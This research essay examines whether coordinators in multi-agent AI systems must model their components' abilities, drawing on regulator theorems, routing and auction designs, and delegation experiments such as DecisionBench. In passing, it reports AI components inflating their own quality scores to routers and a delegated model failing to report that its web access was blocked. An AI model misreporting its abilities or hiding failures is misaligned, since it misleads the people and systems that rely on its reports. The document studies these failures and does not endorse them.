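These calculations show that a capability model is valuable, sometimes enormously, but not that it is logically necessary. People who want a stronger conclusion often cite *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), a paper from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals.

In Conant and Ashby's setup, a system is in some state s, a regulator makes a response r, and the two together determine an outcome z. At an airport, s might include the positions of the aircraft and r the control tower's instructions. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and is zero if the outcome is always the same. They prove that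 the simplest optimal regulator follows a map from states to responses, so it always responds to the same state in the same way.

To prove this, suppose the regulator's responses to a given state sometimes lead to outcome z₁ and sometimes to z₂. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall makes the distribution of outcomes more lopsided, which lowers its entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to a given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and it loses nothing by keeping just one response.

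If the state is the task and the response is the choice of component, this map is just "X to A, Y to B", which is Rice's selection map and contains no success rates. If A were better at everything, the map would send every task to A, and the "model" would be a constant that contains nothing about the tasks. Under the entropy criterion, even a coordinator that sends every task to a broken component counts as an optimal regulator, because it always fails and so its outcome never varies.

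The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that Conant and Ashby's paper might have the most misleading title and summary of any mathematical paper he had seen. He pointed out that a regulator that copies the system's state would count as a model of it, and that the regulator in the proof has perfect information about that state. For a coordinator, this could include knowing in advance whether A will fail on this task, which would make prediction unnecessary. A later post, *a generalization of the good regulator theorem*, allows for partial information and randomness. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, but described those as unnecessarily complex.

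Philosophers and machine learning researchers have also been doubtful. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that the theorem's notion of an internal model is loose enough to cover systems that don't use one, so the theorem provides no evidence that agents need one. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

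Wentworth's repair is more useful for this question. In his version, the regulator sees some data, keeps a summary of it, and then receives further information before it acts. The later information determines which game the regulator has to play. Wentworth assumes that the regulator plays optimally and keeps the smallest summary that lets it do so. He also assumes that the games are varied enough that if two sets of early data support different conclusions about the system, at least one game calls for different play.

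Under these conditions, the summary must be equivalent to the posterior distribution, meaning the probabilities a perfect Bayesian reasoner would assign to the system's possible states after seeing the early data. The summary has to distinguish any two sets of data that lead to different probabilities, because some game requires different play for them. The smallest summary makes no other distinctions, since sets of data that lead to the same probabilities call for the same play in every game.

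For a coordinator, the early data can be its record of past calls, the game can be the next task, and the unknown state can be what the components can do. Its memory must then contain probabilities about the components' abilities, which is a capability model. How detailed the model has to be depends on the choices available. Suppose the record could show that A succeeds on either 90 percent or 70 percent of X tasks. A beats B either way, so a coordinator that only chooses between them can discard the difference. But suppose it can also choose a human expert who always succeeds and charges a fifth of the task's value. The expert nets 80 percent, which is worse than A at 90 percent and better than A at 70 percent, so the coordinator now has to keep track of which figure is right.

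The repaired theorem supports the claim that good coordinators carry a capability model, at least when they learn from their own experience and have options such as declining or referring a task. It does not apply to a script written by a programmer, because the programmer, not the script, remembered the relevant experience. Real coordinators also do not play optimally and have no reason to keep the smallest possible memory, so for them the theorem is a guide to what training tends to favor, not a proof about any particular system.

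### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem of constant "models" by requiring the agent to achieve many different goals, including goals that take many steps. They prove that anyone who can query such an agent about enough goals can work out approximately how its environment behaves.

The environment has a finite number of states and actions. P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The agent's failure rate is δ, which means that for each goal it succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. The depth, n, is the largest number of subgoals that a goal can contain in sequence. For any n above 1, the estimate of P recovered from the agent's choices has an error of at most

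√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. A coordinator, for example, might be told to send 100 X tasks to A, but to bet first on whether at most k or more than k will succeed. A competent coordinator will bet on more than k when k is small and on at most k when k is large. If A succeeds 90 percent of the time, the coordinator will switch near k = 90. An outsider can therefore estimate A's success rate from these bets without seeing the coordinator's code. For P = 0.9, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the formula gives an error of at most 4.5 percentage points.

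Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. They trained the agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and each agent failed completely at some goals. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and their accuracy improved with goal depth at about the rate the theorem predicts.

Since the components are part of the coordinator's environment, this seems to prove that a coordinator has a capability model if it can achieve goals of this kind, but many routers only take a request and make one call. Richens and colleagues prove separately that the choices of an agent that considers only the next step place no useful bound on any of these probabilities. In the two-component example, such an agent's choices would show that A is better than B on X tasks, but they would be the same whether the success rates were 90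 and 40 percent or 20 and 10 percent.

The other assumptions can also fail for coordinators. The environment's probabilities must stay fixed, but they can change if a developer retrains a component. Every state must be reachable from every other, which is no longer true if a bad attempt uses up the only chemical sample. The agent must also see the true state of the environment, which a coordinator without a reliable checker does not.

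Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed this last assumption and extended the result to agents that sometimes choose at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. However, his goals still refer to the true state of the world. He points out that an optimal agent may not need to know the underlying world if its goals refer only to what it observes. So a coordinator whose goal is to return results that look right can be optimal without any information about how often its components are right.

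*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a result that requires only good average performance. It considers pairs of histories that look the same at the last step but call for opposite bets. For example, A may have passed its latest check in both histories, after nearly always succeeding in one and nearly always failing in the other. A coordinator whose memory doesn't distinguish the two must bet badly in at least one of them. Suppose the right bet is at least 75 percent likely to win in each history, and the coordinator's memory confuses such histories in 30 percent of the tested cases. Nayebi's bound then implies that the coordinator loses at least a tenth of the success it could have had. This seems to be the best theoretical argument that a good coordinator must remember how its components have performed, since it assumes neither optimal play nor a minimal memory.

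*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) examines policies that are optimal for only one reward function, which is closer to how engineers train an ordinary router. Its result fits finite agents with partial world models, so a router trained this way might contain information about some aspects of its components but not others.

A model can be recoverable without being stored. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes, about a closely related theorem, that such proofs leave open how, or even whether, the agent represents the model internally. An enormous table of correct bets would satisfy the theorem even though no entry was a success rate. The table would contain the information about the components, but only an outsider who did the calculation would have it in a usable form.

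### Why a self-model does not follow

Richens and colleagues recover the probability of each next state *given* an action. The coordinator supplies the action, so the recovered model doesn't include how the coordinator chooses actions. It doesn't describe the coordinator's mistakes either. The theorem compares the agent with the best possible policy, so often dividing tasks badly only increases δ and makes the estimates less precise.

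Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) formalize this distinction in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*. A model of the environment predicts observations from actions, while a model of the agent predicts actions from observations. A joint model predicts the whole sequence that the two produce together. They show that a state sufficient for one of these predictions need not be sufficient for another. In one of their examples, a full model of the environment needs infinitely many states, but the controller acting in it needs only a few. Evidence that a coordinator models its components well is therefore not evidence that it could predict its own choices.

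In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a version of the theorem that covers systems that regulate themselves, as an animal regulates its body temperature. Even in this case, the model is of the environment. The model may also be trivial, and it depends on an observer who chooses to interpret the system as having beliefs.

None of these results implies a self-model without an added premise. The relocation claim rests on the premise that the components are part of the system, but the mathematics holds without it.

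A less disputable premise is that the coordinator can do some of the work itself. Many language models that coordinate others can also answer a question directly. Answering directly is then one more action with a success rate, and a coordinator that chooses well between answering and delegating must have some information about its own ability. That information is a self-model in the broad sense, though not an indexical one, since the entry for direct answers could look just like the entries for A and B. A coordinator that only delegates has no such entry. Nayebi concludes that no theorem can guarantee that an agent will make distinctions its goals never test. Likewise, if no task depends on the coordinator's own ability, these proofs don't require it to represent that ability.

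A coordinator's records may still contain some information about the coordinator. Baltieri and colleagues warn that a compact model learned from an agent's own experience may describe the environment only as that agent's habits have revealed it. Suppose module B can complete 40 percent of X tasks, but the coordinator always tries A first and calls B only when A has failed. If B fails on every task that A fails on, the log will show a success rate of zero for B on X tasks. That zero results from the coordinator's calling order, but in the log it looks like a fact about B.

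## Designs that keep this knowledge outside a central coordinator

A large system benefits from information about which component can do what, but a central coordinator doesn't have to hold it. Engineers can put it in an index, leave it with the components, or use it once, when they write the workflow. Other designs try to do without it by checking results or paying for them. Several of these designs work well, but some do so by giving the components self-knowledge, which a designer of self-ignorant components wanted to leave out.

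### An index of tasks and services

Drexler proposes a way of matching tasks to services that works more like a library catalogue than a manager. A neural network turns each task into a vector, a list of numbers giving its position in a many-dimensional space. Each service also gets a vector in that space, and engineers train the two kinds of vector together so that a task lands near the services that do it well. The vectors would encode the kind of work (vision, planning, language), its subject, the form of the output and practical conditions such as speed. To assign a task, the system computes its vector and calls the service whose vector is nearest.

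The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity. It is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and close to 0 for most random pairs in a space with many dimensions. Suppose an index has only three dimensions, for translation, arithmetic and drawing, and each of the shoe retailer's three components lies exactly along one of them. A request to translate the column headings might have the vector (0.9, 0.2, 0.1). Its similarity is 0.97 to the translation model, 0.22 to the calculator and 0.11 to the plotting program, so the request goes to the translation model.

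The positions of the vectors hold the knowledge about the components, and nothing in the design reasons about them. These positions amount to a capability model, since Drexler expects distances in a well-trained index to predict performance. Building the index takes the same kind of test scores as Rice's selection map, and engineers have to collect them again when a service changes. Once the index is built, lookups use very little computing power. Drexler cites an algorithm that finds 100 near neighbors among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds on one processor. The retailer Alibaba used the algorithm to recommend items from billions of products.

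The 2017 translation system that Drexler cited, a mixture-of-experts network, does something similar inside a single model. Its managerial component, the gate, scores the model's small expert networks for each fragment of text. The model runs only a few of these experts and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Drexler treats this as another case of looking up near neighbors, and reports that it can increase a network's capacity 100 to 1,000 times with little extra computation.

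But the gate is less flexible than his index. It is trained together with the experts, so its scores are meaningful only for those experts. It also always picks an expert and cannot signal that none is suitable. With the index, engineers could add a service by adding a vector, provided they can determine where it belongs.

An index doesn't split a request into parts, though. The retailer's original request involves translation, arithmetic and drawing, so its vector would lie somewhere between the vectors of all three components. Something has to divide the request before the lookups can start.

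### Components that judge their own competence

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a network of computers, or nodes, in which each node keeps the knowledge of its own abilities. Any node can hand out tasks or take them on. A node with a task to hand out becomes its manager and broadcasts an announcement with a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must include and a deadline. Each node that receives the announcement checks whether it meets the conditions and ranks the task against others on offer. When a node is free, it bids on a task and lists its relevant abilities. The manager compares the bids and awards the contract. The winner may then divide the task and become the manager of the parts.

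Smith's example is a network that maps vehicle traffic. A manager needs signals from a certain area, so it asks for nodes with sensors there. Each sensor node bids to the nearest manager, giving its position and its types of sensor, and the manager picks a set that covers the area. The manager needs only a description of suitable nodes, not a list of them. If it has already identified the right node, it can skip the bidding and award the contract directly. A new node can join just by listening and bidding.

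When no node bids, every suitable node may be busy or may rank other tasks higher, or there may be no suitable node. To find out which, the manager in Smith's design can require an immediate response of "busy", "low ranking" or "ineligible". If every node is ineligible, the manager can loosen the conditions or do the task itself. A contract net can therefore detect that no component is able to do a task, without any part of it holding an estimate of what the whole set can do. This requires many messages and a good deal of human work, because somebody has to specify, for each kind of task, what goes into the announcements and bids and how to rank them.

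Bidding is a poor choice for anyone who wants components without self-models. A node that checks its own sensors and position before bidding uses a representation of its abilities to choose what it does. That is a self-model in the broad sense, though close to the simplest possible one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version for language models in which each bid also includes the model's confidence and an estimate of how long the task will take. This requires the model to predict its own success, and language models are often overconfident.

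Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, built an auction to deal with this overconfidence. A planner splits a question into steps, and every eligible model states how confident it is about each one. A separate program, the calibrator, corrects these figures using data on how well stated confidence has matched results on similar tasks. Each model's bid is then

bid = p^γ − β × C

where p is the corrected confidence, C is the model's cost on a scale from 0 to 1, β sets how much cost matters, and γ (at most 1) makes small differences between high confidences matter less. Suppose γ is 1, a strong model has p = 0.9 and C = 0.8, and a weak one has p = 0.85 and C = 0.1. With β at 0.001, the strong model wins by about 0.90 to 0.85. With β at 0.1, the weak one wins by 0.84 to 0.82.

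On 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, the auction scored 71.9 percent, compared with 68.1 percent for the stronger model alone. On a mathematics contest it scored 93.3 percent against 89.5, but the contest has only 30 problems, so the gap is about one problem. On scientific programming there was almost no gain (44.4 percent against 44.2). Zhou and colleagues attributed this to a calibrator trained on a different kind of code. Each auction had only two models, so these results are weak evidence about a pool of thousands. A pool that large would also need many more queries, because the auction makes an extra one for every pair of step and model.

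The calibrator records how far to trust the bidders, and it is separate from them. So when components estimate their own abilities poorly, much of the capability model returns to the center.

Model cascades have the same problem. In a cascade, a small, cheap model tries each task first and passes it to a larger one when its confidence is low. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested cascades on scoring educational assessments. A cascade of Claude models matched the large model's scoring quality at 76 percent lower cost and 61 percent less delay. With Gemini Lite as the small model, the cascade lost accuracy because that model reported near-maximum confidence in nearly every decision, so its confidence could not be used to choose which ones to pass on.

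Some cascades use an outside program to estimate a model's uncertainty instead of asking the model. As a language model writes, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and the program can measure how spread out those probabilities are. High spread, or entropy, suggests that the model is unsure. The model needn't represent its own uncertainty for the program to calculate it. But this signal can also fail. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found the same near-zero average entropy for right and wrong answers in small models, so no threshold could separate them.

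*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) reports more success with a cascade from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to a 70-billion-parameter one. Calibrated confidence scores routed work better than uncalibrated ones on all five language datasets. Again, the useful signal combined the component's own output with information about the component that was worked out from outside it.

### Checking the result

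A coordinator with a perfect checker can make extra calls instead of relying on knowledge of its components, but real tests detect only some mistakes. In *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*, Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025) studied agents that search large collections of files and write programs to answer questions about them. In one case, an agent took a general protein measurement from the wrong spreadsheet and answered 74 when the correct answer was 60. The program ran normally, so a test that only detects crashes would have missed the mistake. To catch it, a checker would have to know which measurement the question was about, and so would need nearly as much knowledge as the component.

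Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared agents that worked alone and had their outputs joined by a program with agents whose work was first reviewed by a central agent. From the execution logs, they estimated that coordination failures multiplied the work caused by errors by 17.2 without review and by 4.4 with it. Rates of failed tasks varied much less, at roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's rate, so the review seems to have reduced extra work more than it reduced failed tasks. Because the central agent did the reviewing, these figures support having a check but not doing without a coordinator.

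### Workflows that people fix in advance

In the oldest design, people use their knowledge of the modules to write a script that the system follows. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa, 2026) gives the example of drafting a contract. One agent selects a template, a second adapts the clauses, a third checks legal compliance and a fourth assesses the risk, always in that order. The designers had to know what each agent could do, but neither the agents nor the script needs to contain that knowledge.

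One weakness is that when such a system meets a situation with no prepared procedure, it may have to stop or ask a person, as Dumas and colleagues note. A cautious designer may want this behavior. However, the script stops only if it contains a test that detects the problem. Without that test, the retailer who asks why sales fell in the north will get a chart instead of an explanation.

### Passing problems upward and paying for results

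Firms also have to match problems to people, even though no one knows what everyone else knows. In the economist Luis Garicano's theory of knowledge hierarchies (2000), workers at the bottom learn to solve the most common problems and pass the rest up to specialists in rarer ones. Suppose there are three layers, and each solves four fifths of the problems that reach it. Of 1,000 problems, 200 reach the second layer, 40 reach the third and 8 remain unsolved. The experts spend their time only on problems the lower layers couldn't solve, including some they can't solve either.

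A model cascade is a hierarchy of this kind with two layers. No component needs a directory of which problems the others can solve. A worker only has to detect that a problem is still unsolved and send it to the next layer. If a checker detects this instead, the worker needs no information about itself. But a single sequence suits a few layers better than a thousand unrelated specialists, because a problem that only the last specialist can solve has to pass through all the others first.

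Markets use prices for the same purpose. A buyer can compare offers without knowing how the sellers work. Normally each seller needs an estimate of its own costs, which would again mean components with self-models, but payment by results could avoid this. Suppose every call uses one cent of computing power and every result that passes a check earns two cents. A component that succeeds 80 percent of the time gains 0.6 cents per call on average. One that succeeds 40 percent of the time loses 0.2 cents per call on average and eventually runs out of money. Neither needs an estimate of its own success rate, because its balance comes to reflect that rate.

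In principle, a market could maintain a capability model that no component or coordinator holds. But it needs a reliable checker to decide which components get paid, and enough tasks of each kind for the balances to reflect ability. A single balance also combines a component's results across all kinds of tasks, so a component that translates well but loses money on arithmetic could drop out of the market.

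*History Matters* (Lu, Mudireddy et al., 2026) uses virtual money among AI agents and treats each agent's balance as a compact summary of its past dealings. In the basic formulation, every agent has complete information about every other agent's abilities and costs for the task at hand, so the money doesn't replace knowledge of who can do what. It gives agents an incentive to accept work that is costly for them.

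### Roles that nobody assigns

Agents may be able to settle into different roles by themselves. *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how this could happen in a large population.

Pairs of agents repeatedly play a game with two moves, Go and Defer. If both go, each loses 1. If both defer, each gets 3. If one goes and the other defers, the one that goes gets 6 and the other gets 2, an average of 4. Agents that ignore each other's roles and choose at random, as in the game's standard equilibrium, average 2.5. Pairs that can agree on who goes and who defers therefore gain an average of 1.5 per agent.

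Each agent carries a visible, fading summary of its past moves, which Puelma Touzel calls its identity. When two agents meet, each gets a noisy reading of the difference between their records. The agent that appears to have the higher value goes, and the other defers. Both moves then update the records, so a small accidental difference can grow into a stable division between agents that usually go and agents that usually defer.

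Whether the difference between agents grows depends on the loop gain, which is the product of how long the records last, how well agents read them, how clear the signal is and how strongly the situation calls for roles. Roles appear when the gain is above 1, because each round adds more difference than fading removes, while below 1 the differences die away. Each kind of situation has its own gain, so roles can form in one and not in another. For example, if the gain is 1.2 in one situation and 0.6 in a second that calls for roles half as strongly, roles form only in the first.

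In the model, an outside observer also gets some warning. Below the threshold, the spread of the records is proportional to 1 / (1 − gain), so it is twice its minimum at a gain of 0.5 and ten times its minimum at 0.9. Whoever runs the platform could measure the spread before any roles form and adjust the signal or how partners are matched. This may help anyone worried about a system developing organization that nobody designed.

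This design does not help much with assigning work by ability. All the agents in the game are equally good at both moves, and a role is only a convention about who goes first, so the knowledge that spreads through the population is about who will do what rather than who can do it. Each agent also stores its own record and acts on how it compares with others, so the agents do know something about themselves, although in another version the platform keeps the records. The evidence so far comes from derivations and simulations, not experiments on AI systems in use.

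### Self-organized and centrally directed agents compared

Experiments with language models have had mixed results on whether central direction works better. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) ran about 25,000 tasks with teams of agents. In the centralized version, one agent analyzed the task and assigned roles to all the others. In a sequential version, the agents worked in a fixed order, and each read what its predecessors had finished before choosing a role or sitting out. In the fully autonomous version, all the agents chose at the same time, guided only by a history of roles from earlier tasks. Another language model graded the results on a scale from 0.25 to 1.

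With eight agents on hard tasks, the sequential teams averaged 0.724, the centralized teams 0.640 and the fully autonomous teams 0.503. Dochkina attributes the low autonomous score to duplicated work, because the agents couldn't see what the others were doing. The sequential teams kept their advantage with sixteen agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.875 against 0.767), and the advantage was about 12 percent with two open models. So teams did better when agents chose their own roles than when they were assigned them, provided that the order was fixed and every agent could see the finished work.

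These agents had some knowledge of themselves. Dochkina lists the ability to assess its own competence as one of three things a model needs before self-organization helps. Claude chose to sit out 8.6 percent of the time, and the open model GLM-5 only 0.8 percent. In a separate test with eight agents, letting the agents choose their roles instead of assigning fixed ones raised Claude's score slightly, from 0.574 to 0.594, and lowered GLM-5's from 0.574 to 0.519. Two models are weak evidence for such a threshold, especially since GLM-5 still did better in the sequential arrangement than under a coordinator.

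A more serious limit is that all the agents in each team ran the same model, so an agent that sat out was no less able than the others. It had probably found nothing left to add. The experiment therefore shows how equally able agents divide work, but it barely tests whether a system can match tasks to components with different strengths. The tasks were also synthetic, and no person graded the answers.

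Salemi and colleagues come closer to testing that, because their helpers knew different things. They divided a large collection of data files among the helpers, and each helper studied its files in advance. In the centralized version, the main agent called helpers by name and told them what to do. In the other version, it posted a request on a shared "blackboard" without addressing anyone. Each helper decided whether it could contribute, and the main agent chose which replies to use.

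The blackboard outperformed the centralized version on average with all four language models Salemi and colleagues tested. Average scores across three benchmarks rose from 24.0 to 28.5 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 27.6 to 31.4 percent with Claude 4 Opus. On an astronomy collection of 1,556 files, Gemini's score rose from 8.5 to 18.0 percent. The centralized version scored higher in a few subjects with some models. Salemi and colleagues credit the gain to letting helpers select themselves, since a controller can't realistically keep an accurate model of every helper in a large system.

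This is good evidence that a main agent can do without that model. It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from self-selection, though, because the blackboard also cost 1.8 times as much per question. Every helper reads every request, and consulting more helpers might account for part of the gain. The system also still relies on knowledge about the helpers. The main agent can do without it only because each helper compares the request with what it has learned about its own files.

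Kim and colleagues controlled for spending. They gave every arrangement the same instructions, tools and computing budget, and ran 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement using models from 2025. In their decentralized teams, agents debated with each other until they reached a consensus. The success rates on four of their six benchmarks were:

| Task | One agent | Central coordinator | Debate among equals |
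|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Web research | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Office tasks | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Planning in a Minecraft world | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

The kind of task mattered far more than who was in charge. Both kinds of team did much better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts that agents can research at the same time, but much worse on the Minecraft tasks, which are short sequences where each step depends on the one before. Adding agents also tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. This fits Ngo's expectation that capable general systems will often outcompete combinations, at least on tasks that don't split well.

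In another experiment, *Tool-RoCo* (2025), language models controlled several cooperating robots and could activate or dismiss one another. The agents readily activated others but rarely dismissed them, and this imbalance kept them from organizing themselves well enough to cooperate effectively.

### Tasks of a kind that nobody foresaw

Open-ended capability requires more than matching familiar tasks well. A fixed workflow doesn't help with unfamiliar tasks. A contract net helps a little, because a node that encounters an unfamiliar kind of task can request and receive procedures for it over the network, but someone must already have written them. Hierarchies and markets can pass a new problem around until something solves it, as long as a checker can recognize the solution. In Puelma Touzel's model, roles strengthen or fade within a set of situations that is fixed from the start.

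The self-organizing language models do cope with novelty to some degree. Dochkina counted 5,006 different role names, none of them written in advance, from teams of eight agents. The agents could invent these roles because each was a general model, able to act as an architect in one task and an analyst in the next. A designer whose components must be narrow doesn't have this flexibility, because a component such as a calculator can't take on a different role.

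Drexler designed his index for this purpose. He pictures services as tiles that cover a space of tasks, so a job that no service can do falls into a gap between tiles. The gap is hard to recognize because there is always a nearest service, however far away. If we add a fourth dimension to the toy index, for explaining causes, the question about falling sales might have the vector (0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.9). The nearest component would be the calculator, with a similarity of only 0.30, so a rule that rejects anything below 0.6 would correctly report a gap.

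But the network that computes the vectors learns only the distinctions that mattered in its training. If none of the training tasks required finding causes, the fourth dimension won't exist and the vector will be (0.2, 0.3, 0.2). Its similarity to the calculator is then 0.73, so the request passes the test and goes to the calculator. The index handles new tasks that resemble old ones, but it can misroute tasks that differ in a way nobody foresaw. Training the network on a very broad range of requests would make such errors rarer but might not eliminate them.

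When the system does detect a gap, Drexler has it fall back on layers of services that develop other services. The nearest existing services may be good starting points for further training. If not, the task goes to a second layer of services that learn new skills on demand. These cover a much wider range of tasks, but their first use is slow and requires data, computing power and a fuller specification of the task. The third layer consists of AI research services, which search for new network designs, training methods and data.

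Drexler's design goes further towards open-ended capability than the others, but it does so by adding coordinators. He expects these development services to work by delegating tasks and coordinating narrower systems. To fill the gap about falling sales, a development service has to find data that would teach the missing skill, judge whether an existing component is worth adapting and test whether the result works. It can't look those decisions up if the task is new. Everyday requests may need only an index with no self-model, so the harder case for Drexler is the service that has to work out what the system still lacks.

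## Experiments that vary what a coordinator is told about its components

Three 2026 studies gave language-model coordinators different amounts of information about their components and compared their performance. Better information improved results in two of the studies. In the third, it improved the coordinators' choices but left their results unchanged. Differences in how much of the work the coordinator could do itself probably explain much of this disagreement.

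### Coordinators that may do the work themselves

*DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models from seven vendors. Each model took a turn as coordinator, with the other ten available as its components, or "peers". The coordinator could finish a task alone or write out part of it and send that to a named peer, up to ten times per task. The peer received only what the coordinator wrote, not the earlier conversation.

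The tasks came from three existing benchmarks. GAIA's questions take several steps of searching and reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a retailer under a written company policy, and BFCL tests whether a model calls software functions correctly over several turns. Gao and colleagues set aside a fifth of the tasks to measure what each model was good at, which left 425 for the experiment. With 11 coordinators and five conditions, that makes 23,375 runs.

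In the first condition, the coordinator saw only its peers' names. In the next three, its instructions also described each peer's strengths and weaknesses, and it could request a fuller profile. These three conditions used different sources for the descriptions: public claims and leaderboards collected by one person, pass rates on the set-aside tasks, and summaries by two outside language models that had read transcripts of those tasks. In the fifth, the coordinator could request the profiles with pass rates, but its instructions did not describe the peers.

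These profiles are readable capability models. For example, the one for Claude Opus 4.7 lists 9 successes in 11 tasks that involved following a company policy, and 12 in 22 tasks with long inputs.

To score the coordinator's choices of peer, Gao and colleagues used a program to infer from its earlier steps which of seven skills each delegation mainly required. They then counted how often the coordinator chose the peer with the highest pass rate on that skill. With ten peers, a random choice would pick that peer about 10 percent of the time.

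| What the coordinator received | Delegations to the best peer | GAIA score | GAIA delegations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 14.2% | 0.407 | 0.41 |
| Public claims | 7.5% | 0.395 | 0.28 |
| Pass rates in its instructions | 20.8% | 0.403 | 0.31 |
| Judges' summaries | 15.5% | 0.393 | 0.29 |
| Pass rates on request only | 29.5% | 0.408 | 0.19 |

Coordinators that could look up pass rates chose the best peer about twice as often as those given only names, but their task scores hardly changed. Across all three benchmarks, the estimated effects of the four kinds of information ranged from a loss of 1.0 percentage point to a gain of 0.1. The confidence intervals include average gains of at most 1.7 points.

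Coordinators also delegated less often when they could request pass rates, which the percentages don't show. With names only, 48 of the 339 delegations that the program could score went to the best peer. With pass rates on request, 36 of 122 did. Delegations to the best peer therefore fell by 12, while the others fell by 205. The coordinators seem to have used the information mainly to avoid poor delegations.

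The average GAIA task still took less time, 79 seconds instead of 105, and cost 19.9 cents instead of 21.1. *Competence-Aware Orchestration for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger saving with a trained coordinator that uses each model's results on 48 test questions. With stronger models, the coordinator used 36 percent fewer tokens, and accuracy rose. Both results resemble the earlier calculation for a coordinator with a perfect checker, in which predictions reduced the number of calls but did not increase the number of tasks solved.

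However, the instructions for the informed coordinators in DecisionBench also advised them to delegate when a peer had a materially higher pass rate or when they lacked the ability themselves, and not to delegate when the gain was smaller than the cost. The names-only group did not receive this advice, which alone could have reduced delegation. The comparison between the two groups with pass rates is cleaner, because both had the advice and could request the same profiles. Coordinators that had to request the information chose the best peer more often than the other group (29.5 percent against 20.8). Gao and colleagues suggest that a list of names in the instructions leads a coordinator to pick a familiar one without reading the profile.

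The measure of good choices is also crude. Of the 832 scored delegations by informed coordinators, 688 have the same skill label, which the program assigns by default to any function call that is neither a search nor a calculation. "Best peer" therefore mostly means the peer that is best at this catch-all skill. A few combinations of coordinator and benchmark also account for a disproportionate share of the delegations.

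Even the names-only condition gave coordinators some information. A recent language model's training data probably includes a good deal about Claude and Gemini, and some coordinators favored peers from their own vendor.

Public claims led to worse choices than names alone. Other work also suggests that unreliable claims can do harm. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) found that when components can inflate their own quality scores, a router that trusts those scores does worse than one that picks at random. The trusting router averaged 0.55 in simulation, against 0.68 for random choice, and 8.90 against 9.30 with real Claude models. A router with verified scores came close to the best possible result. In a test from *EAIR* (2026), agents rated their own capability, and only one had the policy that the task required. The router failed to choose that agent in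 149 of 240 episodes. These results suggest that systems in which components bid for work may choose poorly unless someone checks the bids.

The average in DecisionBench was flat, but results also differed widely between coordinators. When Gemini 3 Flash could request pass rates, its GAIA score rose from 0.406 to 0.571, and the share of its choices that went to the best peer rose from 11 to 33 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 4.5 to 6.8 points lower on GAIA with every kind of information. Gao and colleagues ran each combination only once, and chance can easily move a score on 133 GAIA tasks by several points. Gemini's improvement is probably too large to be luck alone, but it is also the largest among more than a hundred comparisons.

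### How much ideal delegation might add

Gao and colleagues also estimated how well the coordinators could have done with ideal delegation. For each task in the names-only condition, they found the peer with the highest pass rate on the main skill the task required. They then assumed that the coordinator sent the whole task to that peer and that the peer succeeded at its measured rate. MiniMax-M2.5, for example, scored 0.17 on GAIA, and its estimated score with ideal delegation was 0.80. Averaged over all 11 coordinators, the estimated gain was 27 percentage points on GAIA, 15 on τ-bench and 31 on BFCL.

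This ceiling is optimistic, partly because it is based on the peer with the highest test score, and a peer chosen that way will usually do somewhat worse on new tasks. Suppose ten peers would each succeed on 70 percent of tasks in the long run. If an experimenter tests each on 11 tasks, the highest score will average about 90 percent through luck alone. With 52 tasks each, it will still average almost 80 percent. These sample sizes are realistic, since the Opus profile has 11 tasks for its least tested skill and 52 for the catch-all one.

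The estimate also assumes that no information is lost in the handover. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a coordinator that assigned another model to get growth figures from the World Bank's website. The site blocked automated access, but the second model didn't report this, so the coordinator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. Coordinators also trusted the other model's research less, even though their instructions described it as a specialist in factual questions.

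Gao and colleagues allowed for such losses by recalculating the ceiling with peers that reach only 70 percent of their measured pass rate, which reduced the gains to between 6 and 19 points. This recalculation still leaves out the work of planning the delegation and using the answer. The ceiling may also underestimate the gains, because it assumes that the whole task goes to one peer. A GAIA task typically has three to seven steps, and sending each step to a different peer might work better.

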